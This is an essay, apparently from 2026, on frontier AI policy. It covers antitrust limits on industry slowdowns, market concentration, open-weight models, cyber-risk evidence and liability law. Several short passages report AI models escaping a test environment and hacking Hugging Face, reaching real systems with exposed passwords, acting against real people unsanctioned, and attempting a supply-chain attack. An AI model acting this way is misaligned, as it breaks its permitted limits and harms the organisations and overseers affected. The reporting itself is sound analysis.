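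Guidance binds only the agencies. State attorneys general can still sue, and so can consumers, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* did. A letter from the Justice Department might reassure companies that wanted to test models together, but it would give little protection to companies that had agreed to delay products worth billions of dollars.

Felstead's proposals go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, already guarantees that courts will judge certain projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a process that is public, temporary and open to review. That would answer part of the cartel argument, because cartels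 normally want their restrictions to be secret and permanent. It would not cover an agreement to improve models more slowly across the board, because no particular danger would trigger such an agreement and it would have no obvious end point.

### Would a slowdown help the companies behind?

In his August reply to Gavin Baker, archived by The Code, Amodei gave two more examples of proposals he thought would help smaller competitors: a testing process with stricter tests for frontier models than for others, and "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that preceded his essay. The September essay, however, says that coordination would give frontier developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is reassuring if it means their advantage over one another, but smaller companies gain nothing if it means their advantage over everyone else.

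Suppose the leaders slow to two-thirds of their former speed for 18 months, so that they make only 12 months' worth of progress. A challenger that starts 9 months behind and keeps its old speed would end up 3 months behind. But a challenger that trains on the leaders' output would slow down too. If half of its progress depends on the leaders' speed, it would make 15 months' worth of progress and end up 6 months behind. If all of its progress does, the gap would stay at 9 months.

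The leaders could profit from the same slowdown. In the entry model, each of the four frontier companies earns $4 billion from a generation of models and spends $3.5 billion to develop it. Suppose they have been releasing a generation every 8 months and agree to release one every 12 months instead, while customers keep paying the same amount per year. These figures are illustrative.

| Yearly figures for each company | Earnings before development | Development cost | Profit |
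|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, new generation every 8 months | $6.0bn | $5.25bn | $0.75bn |
| Four companies, new generation every 12 months | $6.0bn | $3.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Five companies, new generation every 12 months | $4.2bn | $3.5bn | $0.67bn |

Profits more than triple, although no company has raised a price. The leaders would be worse off only if their earnings fell by more than 29%, because customers would pay less for slowly improving models or because challengers took them away. So a slowdown can help the companies that are behind and still be very profitable for the leaders.

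Those profits would attract newcomers. In the model, the market now has room for a fifth company, and once it enters, each company makes slightly less profit than before the agreement. The cartel argument is therefore strongest where the fifth company cannot enter, perhaps because it cannot get the chips or raise the $3.5 billion. It is weaker if a rich company such as Meta stays outside the agreement and keeps its old speed.

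Anything that weakens the agreement as a cartel also weakens it as a safety measure, because a challenger that catches up and ignores the limits can build the dangerous model that the leaders held back. To prevent this, the limits would have to bind every company that reaches the frontier. Challengers could then use the slowdown to catch up with the leaders but not to overtake them. Amodei's claim that pacing helps smaller companies is plausible up to that point, but it does not show that a new leader could emerge.

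### Who would check?

Customers can see when a company releases a model but not what it is training. A company could delay its releases and keep using its best models privately to build better ones, which is what worries Amodei. An agreement on pace would therefore have to cover work inside the company, and someone would have to inspect that work. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" in verifying any commitment to slow down. By November Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators, and the White House accord had recommended similar access across the industry.

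Karpf objects that inspectors in banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to come under the industry's influence. But even perfectly independent evaluators would raise an antitrust problem. Cartels tend to collapse because members cheat in secret, so evaluators who could catch a company breaking a safety agreement could also hold a cartel together. They would also learn several rivals' release plans, so their contracts would have to stop them from passing these on.

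It would help if the evaluators reported to a government that also set the limits, because the companies would then no longer be deciding among themselves how hard to compete. In September, Amodei's second step was for frontier companies to coordinate with government support. In the November sequel, Amodei describes it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace, and makes pacing one of five principles for a federal law. A legal limit would remove most of the antitrust problem and could bind Meta as well as the companies that had volunteered, but it would not apply to Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's conditions for a pause, as Felstead reports them, require laboratories in several countries to stop and to verify that the others have stopped, which is far more than a federal law or an antitrust exemption could arrange.

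## Would power concentrate without regulation?

A rule concentrates power only if power would be more widely spread without it. The United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI, and state laws require little beyond disclosure. The 2026 market is therefore a fair guide to what happens when governments leave AI companies mostly alone.

### The market in 2026

Revenue is easier to track than computing capacity, because AI companies rarely say how many chips they use. On the *All-In* podcast in May, the investor Brad Gerstner put the combined yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Shortform (2026). Anthropic's annualized sales rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* If these figures are comparable,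 Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue rose from 30% to almost 60% in about five months. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualized sales had reached $65 billion by August, and that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May.

A great deal of money is going to two companies, but the lead between them seems to have changed hands within months. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing hard at the frontier, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

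Even a market split equally among five companies would score 2,000 on the concentration index used in the GDPR studies, and an unequal split would score higher. The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But if smaller developers had a fifth of the business, five equal leaders would contribute only 1,280 to the score. The score therefore depends heavily on how much business goes to smaller developers.

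By May 2026 Sacks was less content, and compared Anthropic's rise to Standard Oil's, which American courts broke up in 1911. Congress had passed no licensing law in the meantime. Shortform's summary of the podcast attributes Anthropic's growth entirely to businesses' demand for coding and other AI tools, and lists data centres and electricity as the only limits on it. If the comparison with Standard Oil is right, a company can approach a monopoly without a licensing law to protect it.

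### Why the leaders are hard to catch

Scaling laws, the observed patterns by which models improve as developers use more computing power and data, favour whoever can spend the most. AI systems are growing larger and moving into bigger data centres, unlike the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely available. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that the few who can afford the largest systems might capture all the value those systems create.

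A market can grow without making room for more companies. In the entry model, the $100 billion frontier market supports four companies. If the market quadruples, it supports nine at the same cost of entry, but still only four if that cost quadruples too. Companies that compete on quality have a reason to spend their extra revenue on better models, which raises the cost of entry for everyone.

The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues distinguish control of an idea from control of the assets needed to profit from it. A rival may be able to copy a training technique, but it still needs chips, data and a way to reach customers, and established companies can withhold these. Azoulay and his colleagues therefore expect a concentrated market, like those that followed earlier technological upheavals.

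Google has most of these assets. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that Google had more data than anyone else and collected still more as people used its products. Google also designed its own AI chips and ran its own data centres. Howard also argued that companies with full access to the best models could use them to build the next ones faster.

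Start-ups that lack computing capacity usually rent it from the companies they hope to challenge. Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* argues that funding start-ups to break up the AI oligopoly is self-defeating, because the big technology companies sell them cloud services and often end up buying them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three investors sell cloud computing. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* goes further and describes AI as fundamentally about concentrating power in Big Tech. That is too simple for 2026, since Anthropic, founded in 2021, now competes with some of its investors. But it relied on their money and chips, which few other newcomers could obtain on that scale.

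### How close the challengers are

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against a lasting monopoly. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best ones trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Many open-weight models come from China, and in June 2026 Sacks put the American lead over China at 6 to 9 months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A month later, the strong performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3 strengthened his case that approval rules would let China catch up, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

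Competition this close limits how long a leader can charge high prices. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026) that frontier companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Such brief market power is less worrying for customers, but companies must soon pay for another expensive model, which is easier for rich ones.

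American businesses want Chinese models partly to keep American prices down. In July, Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" at a time when every company was spending heavily on AI, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A customer can benefit from this pressure without switching if its supplier believes it might switch.

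Starting a company that builds products with AI is also much easier than starting one that trains frontier models. Lovable, whose software lets people create apps by describing them, raised $400 million at a valuation of $13.3 billion, Kahn reports. The $400 million would pay for about a ninth of the $3.5 billion cost of entry in the model.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If some measure of what models can do doubles every six months, a challenger nine months behind has a model about a third as capable as the leader's. If AI speeds up research so that the measure doubles every three months, the same lag makes the challenger's model an eighth as capable. The estimates of a 6 to 12 month lag are good evidence of competition over ordinary products, but weaker evidence that challengers could keep up if the leaders' own models did much of the research.

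### Market power and political power

Market power is the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers. Political power is the ability to decide what other people may do, or to influence what they believe and how they are governed. Five companies could compete so hard that none had much market power, yet still decide between them who may use the most capable AI.

AI companies already decide who can use some powerful models. Anthropic announced in April that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity through Project Glasswing, and it chose which organisations could take part. This may have been sensible, but no legislature had set the terms. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) says that the people who run the leading laboratories may be thoughtful, but "good intentions are not a governance system", and warns that a company in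 this position can begin to see itself as the governor of a technology as well as its builder.

Wealth gives its owners political influence even if their companies compete. Investment in AI added an estimated $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Splitting a dominant company in two might lower prices, but its owners would be as rich as before, and the two halves could lobby for the same laws.

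A government can have political power over AI even if it doesn't sell AI. After the June order restricting foreign access to Fable 5, Britain began studying what losing American frontier models would cost British businesses. It also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI, according to Kahn. Competition among American laboratories would not help British customers if Washington cut off access to all the laboratories' models.

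### Baker, Sacks and Amodei

In August 2026 three prominent people argued in public about which kind of concentration to fear. The argument began on the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, when Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, repeated a story that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called this "completely false". Baker thanked him for the correction, but replied that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it matched Amodei's public message. The rumour is not evidence of what Anthropic intends, but Baker's main argument did not depend on it. He argued that powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than AI that many people have.

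On 15 August Amodei replied that concentrating AI through regulation versus distributing it widely was "a false choice". He argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway because of the scaling laws, and that open weights would mostly shift that power to the owners of chips, by whom he meant roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware makers.

Amodei also argued that fair institutions can disperse power. Courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, even if they may seem stuffy and elitist, because at their best institutions "vest power in ideas rather than people". Good rules could therefore reduce the dangers of AI, restrain the frontier companies and leave room for open-weight models. In a second part of the post, Amodei attributed the public's dislike of AI to "a crisis of trust" in both companies and governments (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers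 from a crisis of trust*).

Sacks replied on 17 August with nine points. The best-known was that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while his critics thought it "too powerful to centralize". *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that Sacks also accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. Sacks wrote that critics opposed only an industry's use of rules to protect itself from competition, not all regulation. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's large lobbying operation, its network of allied groups and its hiring of former Biden officials.

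The AI industry's support for open-weight models is weak evidence about where power would end up. Baker considered the argument over, saying that almost every major company except Anthropic had signed a letter supporting such models, according to TechFeed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had promoted the letter in July, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it. But Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents them out, so both can profit when a free model gives more people a reason to run AI. Their support is what one would expect if open weights moved power towards the owners of chips, as Amodei says they do.

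Amodei also has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells access to closed models. In July he rejected a ban on open-weight models and said that shielding laboratories from competition "has never been my goal", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wanted tighter controls on chips bound for authoritarian governments and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. He may have good security reasons for both. But distillation is one of the main ways challengers catch up, so a broad crackdown would make it harder for small companies to compete, even if the safety rules exempted them.

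None of Sacks's points above contradicts Amodei's claim about scaling. Lobbying by Anthropic could make concentration worse, but it does not explain why training costs so much. Amodei's claim also does not show that his rules would help, since a market with four companies can still shrink to three.

In a commentary on the exchange in *taxi driver*, mtslive questions whether anyone serious holds either extreme, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, whom Baker had cited on the dangers of concentration, also wants safeguards against biological and cyber risks. mtslive also points out that if the state does not regulate, the companies will decide the same questions themselves. They may be more cautious than a regulator, because they fear the public's reaction to a disaster, or they may be less cautious. No law required OpenAI to pause training, for example, but it paused parts of it for two weeks after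 its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August.

### Howard's case against restricting models

Howard gave a fuller version of the argument against centralising AI three years before Sacks's slogan. He criticised *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper whose authors included several with links to OpenAI or Google. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, enforced by either a regulator or a licensing system.

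The argument starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself because, like a computer or a pen, it can always be misused. Regulators who insist on safety will therefore have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company that makes it can still study the full model, retrain it and use it without filters. If the model handles much of what people read and write, these insiders can also influence what people believe.

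If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, Howard continues, those insiders could become more powerful than any state. Everyone else who wants power will then try to steal the model, bribe someone for it, train their own or get a job controlling it. A board that licenses developers of such models might itself become the most powerful group in the world. Howard expects this to lead to violence or subservience, as large differences in power have often done.

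Howard argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes very powerful, strict rules are unnecessary and do some harm through regulatory capture, which "would be a shame, but we can live with it". If AI keeps improving, the rules create a dangerous elite. By this reasoning, the more powerful people expect AI to become, the more they should worry about restricting it. This reverses the usual argument for regulation, which is that more powerful AI needs stricter rules.

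The weak point in Howard's argument is that it compares restricted models with open ones, when companies restrict their models without any law. The gap he feared between insiders and everyone else already exists, for commercial reasons and because some companies worry about misuse. A law could widen it by forbidding open releases that would otherwise have happened, or make it much harder to reverse.

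Part of the argument is also outdated. Howard estimated that a company could train its own model for about $100 million, and noted that even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies had revenue of $7 billion. Training a model would have cost that company 1.4% of its revenue at Howard's estimate, but would cost half of it at the entry model's $3.5 billion. Howard also suggested that people could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train models, but developers still train the leading models in huge data centres.

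Howard was more right about open-weight models. In July 2023 he said that the best of them matched the cheaper commercial models but not GPT-4, and that they were improving quickly. They have stayed close to the frontier since, and if a licensing law had passed in 2023, it could have stopped many of them. Howard does support some regulation, namely disclosure, rules for high-risk uses, and safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. His argument is therefore much stronger against a licence or a ban on publishing weights than against a law like California's.

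### What open weights disperse

Anyone can copy a published model, but running it takes chips. Suppose each copy needs 10 chips, a leading laboratory has a million chips, and a start-up has a thousand. The laboratory can run 100,000 copies and the start-up can run 100. If the start-up wants to answer its customers' messages, 100 copies may be enough, and its results will be as good as the laboratory's. But if the two are racing to find flaws in software or to design the next model, the laboratory can do a thousand times as much work.

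Open weights therefore limit some kinds of power more than others. They give users independence from the developer, which cannot raise the price of a copy they already have, change its rules or take it away. That independence would matter to the software developers who, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, began to doubt that they could rely on closed models after Anthropic suddenly required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. Open weights also weaken a company's ability to censor or shape what people read, which is Howard's most political worry. They do much less to reduce an advantage that comes from running more copies.

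Open-weight models can also lower prices, by an amount that depends on the supply of chips. Suppose a closed model sells for $10 a unit and costs $2 to run. If an equally good open-weight model appears, several cloud companies can host it, and competition should push the price towards $2. If chips are scarce, the hosts can't serve everyone, so the price will stay higher and the amount above $2 will go to whoever owns the chips. Amodei's claim that open weights shift power to chip owners fits this case best. If chips are plentiful and many companies rent them out, most of the benefit would go to users.

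Public computing would directly address the concentration of chips. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and suggests managing AI like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and strict regulation. Konwinski instead wants a well-funded research commons where scientists outside the big companies could work on advanced models. Public projects would have difficulty matching the companies' scale. Anthropic's revenue in its latest completed quarter was more than $11.5 billion, several times what Britain plans to spend on AI hardware. Public laboratories could also give a government more influence over AI, so they would need independence from whoever was in office.

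### Who can already block a model

Sacks's strongest point is that officials who can stop a model have great power over the company that made it. But American officials had that power in 2026 without a frontier AI law. The June export order that took Fable 5 offline covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

The Pentagon had already used other powers against Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security. The department instead designated it a supply-chain risk, and an official, Emil Michael, described the threat as "fully mature". The day after the designation became final, Michael wrote to Anthropic about contract language: "I think we are very close here." By 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing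 how to work together. MINT Lab (2026) describes how a federal judge, Rita Lin, weighed the designation against this conduct. The sequence suggests bargaining more than a settled view that Anthropic was dangerous.

Other decisions have been hard to follow from outside. Early in August the White House reportedly told AI companies that its planned safety tests would exempt open-weight models. Later that month it reportedly planned to include them once they matched Mythos at hacking, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. The change may have been sensible, but a company deciding whether to publish its weights had no statute to consult. Outside groups have filed freedom-of-information requests for the White House's framework, and Democratic senators have asked to see it. Hashim's *A secret AI framework won’t work* cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment,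 who expects secrecy to remain the default as long as the White House holds the regulatory power.

This supports Amodei's case for institutions. A law with published tests, a duty to treat similar models alike and a right to go to court would be harder to abuse than improvised orders. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* describes a small step in this direction after the June order, when Anthropic and the White House reportedly began to agree on how to measure the severity of a failure in a model's safeguards. But such a law disperses power only if it replaces or limits officials' existing powers. If Congress adds a power to block models without limiting the others, an official who wants to punish a company has one more way to do it.

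The comparison with courts has limits as well. A court usually judges past events and hears from both sides, whereas a testing agency would judge what a model might do and could depend on the developer for much of its information. Small companies would also find it harder to use their rights, since few could afford to fight the Pentagon as Anthropic did.

Having a body outside government regulate frontier AI would reduce officials' direct control. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, much like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. David Sacks called this idea a "Trojan horse" because voluntary standards could become compulsory and put open-weight models at a disadvantage, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Hassabis's proposal did allow for voluntary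 reviews to become binding rules, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Whether open-weight models would suffer depends on the tests and on how much the companies funding the body influence how they are written.

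## Is the danger large enough, and existing law too weak, to need new rules?

It matters less who should control frontier AI if the models are not very dangerous, or if courts and existing agencies can already deal with the harm. These are the first two forms of the objection from lack of need, and neither depends on how rules affect competition.

### The case that the danger is small

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case that AI will change society gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades. They expect AI to keep improving, but argue that its benefits and harms come mostly from its use, which spreads slowly however fast research advances.

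In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Organisations adopt new technology even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, sometimes with good reason. One tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had done well in its maker's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

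Slow adoption is also their main answer to the fear that AI will escape human control. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips from the shop because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. They therefore call the risk of catastrophic misalignment (an AI system doing enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent) "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero.

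In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that criminals don't wait for organisations to adopt a technology. But they argue that AI adds fairly little to what attackers can already do, and that defenders can use it too. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools became a standard part of defence because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

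They also think the best defences lie outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so spam filters and browser warnings protect people better than a model's refusals.

Of these arguments, only the claim that AI gives attackers little extra help depends on limits to what AI can do. The others depend on slow adoption or good defences, so a more capable model would not be enough to refute them.

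Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, some rules may be worthwhile. Derek Thompson, a journalist who discussed their theory with them, summarises their view that new technologies normally go through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did. They support disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and oppose licensing and bans on open-weight models. According to a review in Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

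### The record of warnings

People have often overestimated the dangers of new technology. Dickinson's examples include panics over elevators and magazines. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The American government also restricted encryption software, on which online banking now depends. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nearly nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

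Some people think the danger from Claude Mythos Preview has been overstated. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who said that older models could also find flaws but needed more detailed instructions. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct the model and check its work. Sceptics also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests, and that no disaster followed its release.

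This record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a warning can look false because people acted on it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to fix their software, so the calm that followed doesn't show what an open release would have done.

Some forecasts have also been too low. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate implies growth of less than threefold in a year and the second nearly sixfold, and later models exceeded both trends.

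### What the 2026 tests found

Breaking into a computer system requires finding a flaw in its software and then exploiting it to get in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview on both skills. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

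The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched for flaws, and this subsidy may explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

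These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about finding software flaws, but not about exploiting them. Older automated tools can find an input that crashes a program, but someone still has to work out how to use the crash to break in. Mythos Preview improved most at that step.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. For the December tests, the institute built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the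 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A bank with a security team on duty might notice an intruder well within five hours, but a school or a small hospital might not, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such places "will be at real risk".

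A closed model's safeguards also offer less protection once an open-weight model is equally capable, because users can remove the open-weight model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, anyone with enough chips could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, by about the middle of 2027. The institute cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the most recent jumps.

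In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports another test, with challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult tier.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Software companies began issuing security fixes at record rates during the summer, but by late September observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Until then, this matched what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

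Some of this rise may come from criminals who switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so it doesn't measure the extra harm. But AI can increase harm without any new method of attack. If a gang that could attack ten companies a month can now attack a thousand, far more companies will suffer. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will raise the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without much changing what attackers want. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen the exploitation of flaws increase in step with their discovery.

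Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends heavily on whether defenders can keep up. Horne said developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, whereas a hospital that let an agent change its systems unsupervised could lose access to patient records.

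The cyber danger is no longer small, at least for organisations with weak defences, but nobody has yet shown that it is catastrophic.

### Biological risk and loss of control

The public evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. Amodei, a leading supporter of regulation, wrote in June 2026 that cyber risks had arrived but that biological risks "may soon follow". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may make information easier to get, but argue that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. They also argue that governments can reduce the risk by controlling access to materials and screening orders. The two sides disagree mainly about how far AI can make up for an attacker's lack of skill.

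The possible harm is so large that even a small probability could justify precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. But without an estimate, nobody can be confident that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle rather than a finding about the danger.

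Some evidence from 2026 counts against relying on slow adoption to protect against loss of control. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. During one of the AI Security Institute's tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software the victim relies on.

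Slow adoption by customers could not have prevented these incidents, because developers and testers had already given the models tools and network access. But none of the incidents was a catastrophe, and investigators could study what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover dangerous designs in roughly this way.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to inferring from AI's slow early effects that it resembles past technologies. Its author still thinks the people who make this inference may be giving the right policy advice, because the West needs to strengthen its defences quickly. So someone can believe AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose restrictions on it.

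### What existing law covers

Dickinson argues that the law already has the tools it needs: compensation for harm, enforceable contracts and punishment for crime. Dickinson writes that "fraud is still fraud". General law also applies to companies of every size, so legislators don't have to choose a coverage threshold, and it requires no new agency that incumbents could influence.

Under product liability law, people hurt by a defective product can sue its maker, whether the defect is in how the product was made, in its design, or in a failure to warn users. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, to the extent that it concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. New European rules that expressly cover software are due to apply to products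 sold after 9 December 2026.

This law is harder to apply when a criminal misuses a model. If a hacker uses one to shut down a hospital, the developer will argue that the hacker caused the harm. The hospital may have to show that a safer design was practical, and product liability often excludes purely financial losses. The hospital could also sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. With few precedents, neither side can be sure of the outcome.

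Consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair and deceptive practices. A developer that advertises a model as safe while hiding failed tests is deceiving its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, argued in a 2023 *New York Times* essay, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, that the agency could do a good deal about AI-related fraud, collusion and unfair competition with its existing powers. Khan wanted more enforcement, so her confidence in existing law doesn't support leaving AI companies alone.

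The FTC's powers help only if it is willing to use them. In 2024, under Khan, it accused Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews, of giving its users the means to deceive people. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside its order against the company. A case against a frontier developer for supplying hackers would need a similar legal theory. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover victims' money.

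Sectoral rules apply to an industry whether or not it uses AI. The FDA reviews medical devices, including those that contain AI, and financial regulators limited automated trading after it was thought to have contributed to a market crash in 2010. A regulator can also require banks or power companies to strengthen their defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But no sectoral regulator has a general power to examine a frontier model before criminals get hold of it, and some likely victims, such as small businesses, may have no regulator that checks their security.

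### When the harm is larger than the company

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful enough. Liability has advantages over regulation because companies usually know more than officials about their own risks, and because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone. But liability deters poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, when each victim has lost too little to sue, or when victims may not know whom to sue because the harm is hard to trace or appears years later. Shavell concluded that a combination of liability and regulation is often best.

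Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A precaution that costs $150 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $500 million a year, so it is clearly worthwhile for society. But the developer cannot pay out more than it has. The table shows how much the precaution would reduce the developer's expected payments. All the figures are illustrative.

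| Company's assets | Saving if a court is certain to hold it liable | Saving if the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $50m | $20m |
| $50bn | $250m | $100m |
| $100bn | $500m | $200m |

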